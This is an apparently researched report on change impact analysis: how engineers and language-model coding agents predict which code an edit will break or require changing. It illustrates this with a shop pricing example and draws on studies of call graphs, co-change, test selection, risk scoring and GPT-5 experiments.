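# Can language model agents anticipate the indirect dependencies of their edits?

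## What counts as an indirect dependency of an edit

A function is a named piece of code that takes an input and returns a result. In a large program, dozens of other functions may rely on it, and others may rely on those in turn, so changing it can break code that nobody opened. Engineers call working out such effects change impact analysis. *A Large-Scale Study of Call Graph-based Impact Prediction using Mutation Testing* (2018) adopts the software researcher Bohner's definition, which refers to a proposed change, so the analysis should come before the edit.

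Language models now make such edits as coding agents. An agent here is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands in a loop until it declares the task done. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model builds a prompt from the user's request and some standing instructions. The model responds with either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The software runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This may repeat hundreds of times before the model writes its final message, and the main product is usually the edited code on disk.

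The agent learns about a particular codebase during the task only through that loop, and it can take in only a limited amount. A model can process only as much text at once as fits in its context window, and Codex replaces a long conversation with a shorter version as it nears that limit. Codebases are far bigger than the typical edit. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 repair tasks from open-source Python projects. The average codebase had 438,000 lines, and the average human fix touched about 33 lines in one or two files. An agent can write a good edit after reading almost none of the surrounding code.

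### A pricing function and its five consumers

Suppose a small online shop has a function that looks up the price of an item. It has always returned dollars, so it returns 25 for a $25 shirt. A user asks an agent to make it return cents, and the agent does exactly that, so the function now returns 2500 for the same shirt.

Five other parts of the shop depend on that function, directly or indirectly. Checkout calls it and now charges $2,500 for a shirt. Invoicing calls it and prints the same wrong amount. A tax report adds up the totals from invoicing, so it is also wrong, even though it doesn't call the pricing function directly. An email receipt calls checkout but uses only the order number, so it is unaffected. A refund job calls none of this code, but it reads order amounts from a database table that checkout writes, and it refuses any refund above $500 as a precaution against fraud. Because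 the table now lists the shirt at 2500, the job refuses to refund it.

| Consumer | How it relies on the pricing function | On a call path? | Breaks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Calls it | Yes | Yes |
| Invoicing | Calls it | Yes | Yes |
| Tax report | Calls invoicing | Yes | Yes |
| Email receipt | Calls checkout, uses only the order number | Yes | No |
| Refund job | Reads a table that checkout writes | No | Yes |

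Nothing crashes, because 25 and 2500 are both valid numbers. Someone has to notice.

A consumer is any function, module, service or stored dataset that relies on what the edit changes. Suppose an edit changes a pricing function. Checkout and invoicing rely on it directly. The tax report, the email receipt and the refund job are indirect dependencies because they rely on it through at least one other component, or through something shared, such as a database table or a configuration value.

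The edit to the pricing function is the seed change, the edit that meets the request itself. Its reachable set is everything connected to the changed code by a path in the dependency graph, which engineers extract from the source code to show which components rely on which. If the graph records only calls, the reachable set contains checkout, invoicing, the tax report and the email receipt. *Software World Models* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "blast set" for the components that a change breaks when the system runs. Here, the blast set contains checkout, invoicing, the tax report and the refund job, but not the email receipt.

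The email receipt is reachable in the call graph but doesn't break, because it doesn't use the order total. If someone adds the total to the email, the call graph will stay the same, but the blast set will grow to five members. Su and colleagues built the same distinction into their simulated systems, where renaming a field in a message breaks only the callers that read that field.

The refund job breaks because it depends on checkout through a hidden channel, which is a real dependency missing from the extracted graph. Whether a channel is hidden depends on the extraction tool as much as on the software. An extractor that could analyze database queries would link the refund job to checkout. To imitate imperfect tools, Su and colleagues deleted 60% of the database reads, 35% of the calls between services, and 5% of the imports from the graphs of their simulated systems. Across 90 test changes,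 34.8% of the broken consumers could then be reached only through a deleted link. Because the researchers chose the deletion rates, this figure is weak evidence of how common hidden channels are in industry. Their data from real software libraries is stronger evidence, since its failures are actual test failures in packages that depend on the changed one. Of the 984 records, 137 were breaking changes that the extracted graph missed.

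Code can rely on other code in ways besides calls and tables. A module can import a name from a shared library and fail as soon as that name is removed. A class, which is a template for objects, can inherit behaviour from a parent class, so an edit to the parent can affect every child. Programs that exchange messages rely on the format of the data. A service may depend on a configuration value or on a flag that switches a feature on. Some dependencies involve only timing. In the simulation by Su and colleagues, one change shortens a timeout, the limit on how long a program waits for an answer, and breaks callers that themselves call two or more services. No link in the graph represents that dependency, even before any deletion.

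### What has to change, and how bad it would be

A developer who accepts the switch to cents still has to decide which other code to edit. The impact set is the code that has to be changed as a consequence of the seed change, and it need not match the blast set. Suppose checkout and invoicing each divide the price by 100 as soon as they receive it. The table and the invoices go back to dollars, and the tax report and the refund job work again without anyone opening them. The impact set then has two members, although the seed change alone broke four components. Suppose instead that the shop decides to store cents everywhere. Now the tax report and the refund job need edits too. (Rows that checkout wrote while the fault was live stay wrong either way.)

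People find it hard to draw this line in real code. Stengg, Macho and Pinzger (2026), in *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis*, sorted the changes in Java bug fixes into seed, impacted and unrelated. In their example of an impacted change, which resembles the shop example, a method starts sorting its results differently, and callers that relied on the old order have to change. Three evaluators with several years of Java experience independently labelled the same 100 commits (saved sets of edits). Any two evaluators' labels overlapped by about 50% for seed changes and 51% for impacted ones, where 100% would mean identical sets. They settled differences by majority vote and discussion. The finished dataset contains 498 seed changes and 1,327 impacted ones. These counts can make knock-on edits look more common than they are, because the study dropped 117 of 400 sampled commits for lacking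 a seed change or an impacted one. Any score for predicting impact sets depends on labels that experienced evaluators can disagree about. Blast sets are less open to interpretation, because running a component shows whether it works.

The blast radius of a change is how much harm it would do if it went wrong. It is the size of the change's blast set weighted by severity, since a count of broken components leaves out how much each one matters. A checkout that charges a hundred times the price is a worse failure than a wrong tax report, because the checkout needs fixing immediately and the report only needs fixing before the filing date.

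### Scoring a prediction

An easy forecast for the shop is that everything on a call path breaks. That names checkout, invoicing, the tax report and the email receipt. Precision is the share of predicted items that are right, and three of the four are, so it comes to 0.75. Recall is the share of right items that the forecast included. Four components break and the forecast names three of them, so recall is 0.75 as well. The usual summary is F1, the harmonic mean of the two:

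F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.75 / 1.5 = 0.75

F1 counts the two mistakes equally, but missing the refund job is much worse in practice because customers don't get their refunds, while the false alarm about the email receipt only gives someone a few minutes of extra reading.

A more cautious forecast, that only the direct callers break, has perfect precision and a recall of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67. The forecast that all five consumers break scores higher than either, with precision 0.8, recall 1 and F1 0.89, but only because the example is so small. If the shop had 95 more components unrelated to prices, the forecast that every component breaks would have a precision of 0.04 and an F1 of about 0.08. So an F1 score means little unless we know how many unaffected components the forecaster had to leave out. Scores for impact sets and blast sets also measure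 different things, even when both come from the same change.

### Two kinds of test

Most evidence about agents comes from automated tests, short programs that run a piece of the software and compare the result with an expected one. To build their benchmark, Jimenez and colleagues gathered about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 Python projects. They ran the tests before and after each candidate human fix and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. These fail-to-pass tests check whether the requested change happened. Pass-to-pass tests, which pass before the change and should still pass after it, are meant to detect regressions, or behaviour that the change broke. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the agent sees neither kind of test, and its edit has to pass both.

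*StatePortal* (2026) makes explicit that the labels describe how a test behaves on two particular versions of the code. In the shop, a test that checks that the shirt's price is 2500 is fail-to-pass. A test that places an order for the shirt and then refunds it is pass-to-pass, if the human fix handled checkout. The old test that checks for 25 is neither. It should fail after a correct edit, because the user asked for that behaviour to change.

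Tasks in the original benchmark come with a median of 51 further tests for existing behaviour. These tests protect only the behaviour they exercise. If the refund test inserts its own row containing 25 into the table instead of running checkout first, it will pass while real refunds fail. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of this sort in jsoup, a Java library for reading web pages. A change to one method that decides how to indent the output made tests in several packages fail. Another test kept passing because it strips out line breaks before it compares the text, so it no longer checked the behaviour that had changed.

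Failed tasks can also be misleading. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently, and found material flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a specific implementation detail, such as a function name absent from the task description. A failed task may therefore mean that the edit broke something, missed the request, or was fine. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) argues for reporting regressions separately from unmet requests, which at least shows whether existing behaviour survived.

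### Finding, predicting, acting and checking

An engineer who handles the pricing change well does four separate things. She finds all five consumers that the change could affect, including the refund job, which can't be found by following calls. She predicts which of them will break, and rules out the email receipt. She acts on the prediction, perhaps by converting the price inside checkout and invoicing, or by leaving the old function alone and adding a new one that returns cents. Then she checks her work by running the tests and trying a refund.

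An agent can succeed at any of these steps and fail at the next. For example, it can list the refund job but wrongly judge it safe, or predict the failure and submit the edit anyway. It can also look for dependencies and miss them. In one case from *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), an agent checked for earlier expectations before it redesigned some code, concluded that there were none to preserve, and broke two tests from its own earlier work.

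Suppose the agent submits the pricing change and every test passes. It may have anticipated that changing the function would break checkout. It may instead have changed the function, seen a checkout test fail and then patched checkout. Or it may have added a second function out of habit, without considering what code used the first. The submitted code can be identical whether or not the agent predicted the problem.

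*ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports a run in which an agent learned of the damage only after causing it. The task was to fix a crash during uploads in requests, a Python library for communicating with websites. The agent's fix converted a piece of text into raw bytes, and at step 24 its notes recorded 43 tests that the conversion had broken. It was still patching around that fix when the run ended at step 50, with the task unresolved. Had the patching worked, a benchmark that checks only final patches would have counted the run as a success, even though the agent had not anticipated the damage.

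Agents also need a failure to react to before they can make this kind of repair. Shang and colleagues describe the agents in their study as working in an "execute-fail-fix" loop, which responds to tests that break but not to tests that keep passing for the wrong reason. In the shop example, an agent could respond to a failing checkout test by dividing by 100 only on the line that charges the card. The test would then pass, but the table would still hold cents and the refund job would stay broken. The report later covers measured regression rates, which bear on how often agents leave this kind of damage behind.

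Evidence of anticipation has to come from before the edit. Ge and colleagues train a model to write down a forecast before every action, such as whether the next test run will pass, and then compare it with what happens. These are real predictions, but they cover only the checks the agent chose to run, so an agent that never thinks of refunds isn't marked wrong for overlooking them. Su and colleagues test anticipation more directly. Their agents list the consumers that a fixed change might affect, then choose which ones to adapt before the change goes live. The researchers score the list for recall and separately count the services left broken, which lets them distinguish an agent that foresaw a failure and did nothing about it from one that never foresaw it.

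## How engineers estimate the reach of a change

Developers at one maker of industrial automation systems must fill in a form with twelve questions before they commit a change to the source code. The form asks which modules the change modifies, which library items and documents it affects, and which tests need to be rerun, among other things. *Software Engineers’ Information Seeking Behavior in Change Impact Analysis* (Borg, Alégroth and Runeson, 2017) reproduces it. The software, which has over a million lines of code, is safety-critical, so the completed forms become part of the safety case the company presents to an outside assessor.

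Borg and colleagues note that most industrial work of this kind is manual. Bohner's definition, which they give in full, covers two tasks. One is working out the possible consequences of a change, which means forecasting the blast set. The other is estimating what else needs modifying, which means forecasting the impact set. Bohner and Arnold's 1996 book *Software Change Impact Analysis* brought together early work on both. Automatic methods differ in which set they estimate, and some work only after the edit has been written.

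### Tracing the dependency graph

The most direct method is to follow the dependency graph backwards from the code that will change. For the shop, a tool would first read every source file and record four links: checkout and invoicing call the pricing function, the tax report calls invoicing, and the email receipt calls checkout.

Those links run from each caller to the code it calls. The tool needs to travel the other way, so it reverses them. Then it collects callers in rounds, starting with a set R₀ that contains only the pricing function:

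Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ plus everything that calls a member of Rₖ

The first round adds checkout and invoicing, and the second adds the tax report and the email receipt. The third adds nothing, so the tool stops. Because it never processes the same component twice, it also stops when functions call each other in a circle, and it is fast even on a large graph. It needs only the location of the edit, so an engineer can run it before writing anything.

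The tool wrongly flagged the email receipt and missed the refund job. It cannot avoid false alarms like the email receipt because it ignores what the edit does. If the user had only asked to rename a variable inside the pricing function, the tool would have returned the same four components, and none of them would have broken.

Some tools trace imports between files instead of calls between functions, which takes less computation but is less exact. If the pricing function shares a file with a function that formats product names, these tools treat every page that imports the file as using prices, even if the page only prints a name.

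Real programs also have calls that are hard to resolve. Suppose the shop has ordinary, wholesale and gift-card price lists, each with its own version of the pricing function, and checkout calls the version for the order's price list. The program picks the version while it runs, which programmers call dynamic dispatch. A cautious extractor links checkout to all three versions. But a report that handles only wholesale orders might use the same call, and the graph would then show a change to gift-card pricing reaching the report, though the change can't affect it in practice. An extractor that guesses one version produces a shorter list of affected code but misses real links.

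A program can also read a function's name from a configuration file and look the function up by that name as it runs, a technique called reflection. The source code contains no ordinary call to the function, so an extractor that looks for calls does not record the dependency.

In the shop example, the trace misses the refund job because the dependency runs through shared data. An extractor that reads database queries would let the trace find that job, but the trace would also flag every other program that reads the table, including a packing list that needs only the address. Adding links to prevent misses therefore tends to cause false alarms.

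*A comparison of programmers' opinions in change impact analysis* (Tóth, 2010) uses a small example to show how much the dependencies found vary with the kind of link counted. Class A holds a number, class B stores one, and class C copies A's number into B. A call graph shows only that C depends on A and B. Program slicing, which follows values as well as the order of steps, also finds that B depends on A, because A's number ends up in B. A looser method called static execute-after links two pieces of code whenever one might run after the other, so here it links every class to every other. For the same seven starting points in a real Java program with 30 classes, the call graph gave 15 dependencies, slicing gave 13 and execute-after gave 62.

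Slicing could show that the change doesn't affect the email receipt, since the price never flows into the order number. It would still miss the refund job unless it could follow the price as it is written to the table and read back. Slicing can also take too much memory on large programs, so Tóth had to pick a fairly small one.

### From affected code to affected tests

Running every test after every edit is slow, so engineers also use dependencies to decide which tests to rerun, a practice called regression test selection. Rothermel and Harrold's 1997 method starts with a record of which parts of the old program each test ran through. It then compares the old and new versions as flowcharts. Where the flowcharts diverge, it selects every test that passed through that point.

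Rothermel and Harrold called their method safe, meaning that under certain conditions it selects every test that could expose a fault in the new version. This doesn't guarantee that the tests will catch every fault. For example, the shop edit breaks real refunds but can't change the result of the refund test that inserts its own row, so a safe method would correctly leave that test out.

Chianti, a Java tool that Ren and colleagues presented in 2004, also compares two versions of a program. It splits the difference into small units, such as one changed method or one added field, and uses each test's call graph to find the units that could alter that test's behaviour. The researchers tried it on the history of Daikon, a program that infers properties of other programs from their executions. On average, Chianti marked 52% of Daikon's unit tests as potentially affected by an edit. Each of these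 tests depended on only about 4% of the small units, so a developer with a newly failing test would have had few changes to check. But a list of half the tests doesn't help much in predicting which ones will break.

An "affected" test is one that could behave differently after a change, but *Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing* (Memon, Gao et al., 2017) shows that affected tests rarely do. Most of Google's two billion lines of code were in a single repository, and developers made about one change per second. Files in the repository list the packages that each package needs. Google's testing system traced these dependencies backwards to find every test that depended on a changed file, directly or through other packages. A single change could affect 1.6 million test targets, Google's term for runnable bundles of tests.

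During one month in 2016, changes reached about 5.56 million different targets. After the researchers removed flaky tests, which pass or fail for reasons unrelated to the code, only 1.23% had detected a breakage or a fix. A forecast that every reachable target would change its result at least once that month would have had a precision of about 0.01. We can't calculate its recall from these data, because the system didn't routinely run tests that the trace had left out.

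Memon and colleagues then measured distance as the smallest number of dependency links between a test and a changed file. Distances ran as high as 43, but tests more than ten links away hardly ever broke. They reason that a package uses only some of the code in the packages it depends on, so the chance of a real effect shrinks with every link. In a simulation, dropping every test more than ten links away saved 42% of computing resources and missed no breakage or fix. A cutoff of six saved 55%, also with no misses, although this is hard to reconcile with their finding that most real breakages and fixes were between five and ten links away.

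They warn that other companies may need a different cutoff. Distance also can't separate a false alarm from a real failure at the same depth. In the shop, the tax report and the email receipt are both two links from the pricing function, but only the tax report breaks.

### Files that change together

A project's commit history contains evidence of dependencies that a parser can't detect. If developers have often edited the refund job along with the pricing function, the two are probably connected, even if nobody has written down how. Robbes, Pollet and Lanza (2008) call this pattern logical coupling (also known as co-change) and describe it as a sign of implicit dependencies.

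Zimmermann and colleagues used it in 2005 to suggest further edits to programmers, much as an online shop tells customers what other buyers chose. Their method rests on two numbers:

support(A, B) = the number of commits that changed both A and B

confidence(A → B) = support(A, B) / the number of commits that changed A

Suppose 20 past commits changed the file that holds the pricing function. The tool counts how many of those commits also changed each of the other files. It flags any file with a confidence of at least 0.4 (here, 8 of the 20 commits), a cutoff that Tóth used.

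| File | Support | Confidence | Flagged? | Breaks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | 12 | 0.60 | Yes | Yes |
| Invoicing | 9 | 0.45 | Yes | Yes |
| Refund job | 8 | 0.40 | Yes | Yes |
| Tax report | 2 | 0.10 | No | Yes |
| Email receipt | 1 | 0.05 | No | No |
| Version number | 20 | 1.00 | Yes | No |

In this invented history, co-change correctly flags the refund job and leaves out the email receipt, the two cases that the call graph got wrong. But it misses the tax report, which rarely needed an edit of its own, and wrongly flags a file that developers update in every commit. Its precision and recall are both 0.75, the same as the call graph's. An engineer who checked everything on both lists would find all four broken components, along with two false alarms.

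Support matters because confidence is unreliable when there are few commits. If the pricing file had changed only once, every other file in that commit would have a confidence of 1. Confidence also depends on direction. If the refund job has changed in ten commits and eight of those also changed the pricing file, the confidence from the refund job to the pricing file is 0.8, twice the confidence in the other direction. Neither measure helps with new code, because it has no commit history.

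The cutoff greatly affects the length of the list. In Tóth's Java program, which had only 92 commits, a cutoff of 0.4 gave 37 dependencies for the seven starting points and a cutoff of 1 gave four. Tóth chose 0.4 partly to keep the pooled list of dependencies from getting too long, so it shouldn't be taken as a tested standard.

Some files appear together only because a developer saved unrelated work in one commit. The usual measure makes this worse by treating every file in a commit alike, regardless of how much each one changed. Robbes and colleagues proposed alternatives that consider the content of the edits. In *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data*, Jungwirth, Nömmer and colleagues (2026) checked how common the problem is. They took 150 commits that changed both code and tests from three large projects, and rated how focused each commit was and how closely its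 code and tests were related. On a five-point scale, 88% scored at least 4 on both. This is encouraging for well-run projects, but it may not hold for a repository where people save a week's work at once.

Co-change is also based on what developers remembered to edit, so it is a better guide to the impact set than to the blast set. If the shop's developers had forgotten to update the tax report after every past price change, the next developer to rely on that history would see no reason to update it.

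### Predicting which tests will fail

A company that runs millions of tests can train a model on its record of which tests failed after each change. Facebook's *Predictive test selection* describes a system trained this way, which chooses a small set of tests for each new change. After more than a year of use, it was catching over 99.9% of regressions before other engineers could see them in the shared code, while running a third of the tests that depended on the modified code.

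It was slightly worse at catching individual test failures, with a guaranteed rate of over 95%, because one faulty change can make several tests fail and running any one of them is enough to stop it. Both percentages leave out damage that no existing test detects, and a model trained on test results can't learn about that damage either.

Google took a similar route after dependency tracing alone required too many resources. *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction* (Kondareddy, Azad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that still starts by tracing dependencies. A model then scores each reachable target from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to have newly broken since the last run, and the system runs the highest-scoring targets roughly every 20 minutes. With a budget of 25% of targets, it detected 85% of breakages. The median time to find a newly broken target fell from 107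 minutes to 37. Google still runs the full set of affected tests, but less often, to catch failures the model misses.

Kondareddy and colleagues warn that the scores aren't probabilities. A target with a score of 0.8 is more likely to break than one with 0.4, but it may not be twice as likely, and it may not break 80% of the time. The scores are still enough for ranking tests. An engineer who wanted the break probability of one consumer, perhaps to weigh it against the harm a failure would do, would first have to check the scores against how often targets actually broke.

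Failure histories are often incomplete because many projects delete test results after a week or two, and many of the recorded failures are flaky. Jungwirth and colleagues examined 1,065 failures in JabRef, an open-source program for managing references, and found that over 90% were flaky. They train on co-change instead, counting a test as relevant to a commit if developers edited it in the same commit as the production code. This training needs no test results.

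The model's inputs describe the change, the test and how they relate. They include the number of changed files and lines, how often each file changed recently, how much of a file path the test shares with the changed code, and how similar the two are in wording. The model scores each test and ranks the tests by score. The researchers tried it on BMW's self-driving software, on a code-quality product called Teamscale, and on GitLab, a platform for hosting and building software. Each has over a million lines of code and thousands of tests.

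They judged the order by a measure called the average percentage of faults detected, or APFD. If each failing test counts as one fault, it is:

APFD = 1 − (sum of the failing tests' positions) / (tests × failing tests) + 1 / (2 × tests)

Suppose two of 100 tests fail, and the model puts them fifth and fifteenth. Then APFD is 1 − 20/200 + 1/200, or 0.905. A random order averages about 0.5.

| How the tests were put in order | BMW | Teamscale | GitLab |
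|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on past failures | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| The same, without recent failure rates | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Model trained on co-change | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Similar wording in test and changed code | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Tests that changed with the code before | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Random | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The model trained on past failures did best in every case, but its lead over the co-change model was statistically significant only on GitLab. Part of its advantage came from data on which tests had failed recently, and its score dropped sharply on Teamscale and GitLab without that data. Tests that failed recently often fail again, so a model can predict these failures without any information about how the edit and the test are connected. This doesn't help predict a test's first failure, and 39% of the failing tests had no earlier failure on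 record.

On Teamscale, picking the tests that had changed with the code before scored 0.58, barely better than chance, while a model trained on that co-change history scored 0.88. The model can rank a test highly because the test resembles others that changed with similar code, even if that test and the code being edited never appeared in the same commit.

Jungwirth and colleagues also read the commits where their model did worse than random. BMW had two, and in both the failing test covered a large part of the program and nobody had edited the test during the period. Teamscale had six. Several were due to technicalities, such as failures that an earlier commit had caused, but in one the change did cause the failure, through a connection so indirect that the model missed it. All 25 cases at GitLab were failures that already existed on the main branch. Failures missed because of a long chain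 of dependencies therefore look rare here, but the researchers only read commits where the whole ranking was poor, so they could have overlooked a single distant failure in a commit that otherwise scored well.

### Scoring the change as a whole

A release engineer may only need to know whether a change is safe to ship today. To help with that decision, Meta built a model that gives each proposed change a single score for how likely it is to cause a severe fault that affects users. The company can then hold back the riskiest changes for review or until a quieter time.

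*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) compares Meta's models for predicting which changes will cause severe faults with a random baseline. Holding back a random 10% of changes would catch about 10% of the severe faults. The paper reports that a simple statistical model, trained on past changes that had caused severe faults, caught 18.7% of the faults when it held back the riskiest 5% of changes, 27.9% at 10% and 84.6% at 50%. Language models trained for the same purpose caught 1.40, 1.52 and 1.05 times as many, or about 26%, 42% and 89%. Even with the language models, most severe faults came from changes outside the 10% rated riskiest.

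The scores were still useful, because the alternative was to block safe and risky changes alike. Some teams at Meta used to freeze large parts of the code during busy periods such as the holiday shopping week. Meta (2025) says its risk score, by then produced by a fine-tuned version of its Llama language model, let developers ship more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked during one major event in 2024, with minimal effect on live systems. In the winter of 2023, Meta's model gated 16% of changes. Developers shipped 42% more changes than in the previous year, and outages fell by 52%. A comparison between two years can't show how much of that fall was due to the model.

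Amazon's Prime Video, which freezes all deployments during live events, has tested a risk score that uses only the text of the edit. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) explains that the score does not use history because the company's services change so often that their history goes stale, and because new teams have no history to learn from. On 2024 data held out from training, the model's precision was 0.926 and its recall was 0.788.

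About 5% of Prime Video's commits have historically caused incidents. If the test data had the same rate, 50 of every 1,000 commits would be risky. The model would flag about 43 commits, 39 of them risky, and miss the other 11 risky ones. At Meta, gating a similar share of changes caught at most about a quarter of severe faults, but the figures aren't comparable enough to say which model is better, because the companies define incidents differently and Prime Video had not yet tried its model during a live event.

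These scores partly reflect severity, unlike a list of reachable code, because the training labels are incidents. But a score doesn't show where the damage would be. If the shop's engineers learned that the switch to cents was in the riskiest 5% of changes, they would know to check it more carefully, and would still have to find the refund job themselves.

### How well developers predict unaided

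People are the natural baseline, but there is less evidence about them than one might expect. *How Well Do Experienced Software Developers Predict Software Change* (Lindvall and Sandahl, 1998) reports a four-year case study of an industrial project. As part of their normal work on two releases, experienced developers predicted which classes each new requirement would force them to change. Most of the classes they named did change, but so did many more that they hadn't named. Their precision was high and their recall was low, and they were unaware of both.

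A short list that is nearly all correct can feel complete, which may be why the developers didn't notice what they were missing. The study measured impact sets, so it shows that developers underestimated how much they would have to edit, but not how much they would have broken if they had stopped at their own lists.

For *Impact of Experience on Maintenance Skills*, Jørgensen and Sjøberg (2002) interviewed 54 maintainers at a Norwegian company and asked a broader question. Just after each maintainer had read the description of a new task, they asked, "Do you think you know how to solve the task?" They told the maintainers to say yes only if the risk of major unexpected problems was very low. After the task, they asked whether any such problems had come up. Common problems included ripple effects through other code.

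The maintainers were right 31 times, too optimistic ten times and too pessimistic 13 times. Major problems occurred in 18 tasks, and the maintainers had predicted them in eight of those, a recall of 0.44. They had predicted major problems in 21 tasks overall, which gives a precision of 0.38. Someone who predicted "no problems" every time would have been right 36 times, five more than the maintainers, but would have missed every major problem.

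Jørgensen and Sjøberg compared the maintainers' predictions with a rule that predicts problems for any change of 75 lines or more. The rule made slightly fewer errors overall and slightly fewer overoptimistic predictions. They acknowledge that it had an unfair advantage because it used the final size of the change, which nobody knows at the start. They also chose the 75-line limit using the same tasks, although any limit between 50 and 100 worked about as well.

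Maintainers who knew the application well ran into fewer major problems, but they were no better at predicting when problems would come. The researchers suspect that a lack of feedback was an important reason. The company kept no historical data for planning and had no formal risk analysis, so a maintainer who made a bad forecast might never have found out. With 54 people, the study could also have missed a modest benefit from experience.

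Tóth compared people directly with tools. Eleven programmers, most of them students or doctoral students, examined the seven starting points in the Java program. None of them knew the program. Using a tool that showed neighbouring code one step at a time, they marked everything that a change might affect. Their lists ranged from six to 39 dependencies. On average, a programmer found only 22% of the dependencies in the call graph, which are the easiest for a machine to find. One programmer found none of those but listed 15 of other kinds.

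In a second round, the programmers voted on a pooled list of every dependency that a person or algorithm had suggested. They accepted 49% of the call-graph dependencies on average. Some of the increase may come from the voting, since "I think there is a dependency" counted as acceptance. But the programmers also no longer had to keep a whole chain of links in their heads, as they had with the first-round tool.

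The algorithms weren't a complete substitute either. In both rounds, an average of 18% of the dependencies that a programmer named matched none of the algorithms' links, not even the 62 from execute-after. Some of these may have been mistakes and others real dependencies that don't appear in the calls. There is no way to tell which were which, because the changes were hypothetical and nobody ran the program to see what broke.

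## How well language models name the code a change affects

Unlike a tool that traces a dependency graph, a language model can read the edit and the bug report behind it. It could in principle rule out the shop's email receipt and also notice links that don't run through calls. Researchers have tested how well models forecast the impact set by giving a model a seed change, asking it to list the other code that has to change, and comparing the list with what developers edited. The best F1 in these studies is about 33%.

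### Where the answer key comes from

Most researchers build the answer key from finished commits, treating one edit in a commit as the seed and the other edits as its impact set. Yan, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Code Understanding for Impact Analysis*, did this with 910 bug-fix commits from 25 open-source Java projects and called the result ALEXANDRIA. Other researchers had already checked these commits line by line to separate each bug fix from unrelated edits.

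A commit doesn't record which edit came first, so Yan and colleagues used each changed method (a function that belongs to a class) as the seed in turn. This gave 4,405 tasks. The average task had 15 right answers among 3,346 candidate methods. The average commit changed only about five methods, but large commits raise the average number of answers per task because a commit that changed 50 methods produces 50 tasks with 49 answers each.

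Using every method as a seed also mixes up cause and effect. If a developer edited the pricing function, checkout and invoicing together, one of the three tasks would start from checkout, and the tool would have to name the pricing function as a consequence.

Yan and colleagues tested a tool called ATHENA on these tasks. It uses a small language model to turn each method's text into a list of numbers, then combines that list with those of methods in the same class or linked to it by a call. It ranks methods by how similar their numbers are to the seed's. ATHENA's top ten included at least one correct method in 81% of tasks, compared with 70% for an older technique based on shared vocabulary.

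Much of that success came from the fact that developers often edit several methods in the same class. When the researchers dropped the blending and just moved every method in the seed's class closer to the seed, the overall ranking was slightly better than ATHENA's. When they counted only methods outside the seed's class, ATHENA's top-ten rate fell to 62%.

In *A Dataset and Preliminary Study of Using GPT-5 for Code-change Impact Analysis*, Stengg, Macho and Pinzger (2025) instead identified the seeds by hand in 40 commits from ALEXANDRIA. They then built CONSTANTINOPLE, the larger hand-labelled dataset described earlier. It has 1,931 changed pieces of code from 263 commits in 22 Java projects, and a commit can have several seeds. Unlike ALEXANDRIA, it also covers classes, fields (values stored in an object) and newly written methods.

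The labels still depend on judgement. Developers sometimes commit the same fix twice, so the evaluators labelled some identical edits more than once. Stengg and colleagues found 27 bug reports with such repeats. The repeated labels matched fully for 18 reports, partly for four and not at all for five.

### One commit by hand

In one of the 40 commits, the seed change turns a class's counter, loadCounter, from a plain whole number into an AtomicInteger, which several parts of a program can safely update at once.

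The impact set depends on how the new type differs from the old one. A plain number field in Java starts at zero automatically, but an AtomicInteger doesn't exist until some code creates it, so the constructor, which sets up each new object of the class, has to create one. Java also doesn't allow the "++" shorthand for adding one to an AtomicInteger, so any method that uses it on the counter has to change too.

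The constructor is the harder of the two to find. It had no need to mention the counter before, so a search for code that uses the counter could miss it. Stengg and colleagues give it as an example of a dependency that existing tools struggle to capture.

If the constructor is the only right answer, a model that names it along with two unaffected methods has a precision of 33%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 50%. A model that names only the two unaffected methods scores zero. A model that names the constructor but gets its parameter type wrong also scores zero, because the scoring requires an exact match.

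An agent that could compile the code wouldn't need to predict any of this. The commit also marks the new counter as final, and a Java class that never sets a final field doesn't compile. An agent that made only the seed change would get an error about the counter when it built the project. It could then fix the constructor, but that wouldn't show it had anticipated the dependency.

### Asking GPT-5 directly

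In the 2025 study, Stengg and colleagues gave GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini the names of the seed changes and a link to the project on GitHub as it stood before the commit. The models could browse the code through web search. The researchers asked them for the full name of everything that had to change because of the seed changes.

GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini both had a median precision, recall and F1 of 0%. GPT-5's upper-quartile F1 was 22%, meaning that a quarter of commits scored at least that much, while GPT-5-mini's was 0%.

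This first prompt named the changed code but didn't describe the edit. When the researchers added the lines that each seed change inserted and deleted to the prompt, GPT-5's upper quartile rose to 40%. Its median stayed at zero, so for at least half the commits it still gave no correct name in exactly the right form.

Web search was also a poor substitute for having the files. In the second experiment, GPT-5-mini didn't open any of the project's folders for 22 of the 40 commits. The study is small and ran each prompt once, so it is better evidence that plain prompting is unreliable than of what GPT-5 could do with proper tools.

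### Widening the search, then narrowing it

Later systems give the model a list of candidates to start from. *From Seed to Scope* (Yadavally and Nguyen, 2026) uses a bug in Apache Ivy, which manages the libraries a Java project needs, to explain why the list should draw on more than method calls. The developers started the fix in a method called computeConflicts and also edited code in two other classes. Following calls from computeConflicts leads to none of the other edited methods and to several that didn't need to change. The commit history does link the three files, which had changed together in eight earlier commits. But this history is noisy, since one of those commits changed 282 files.

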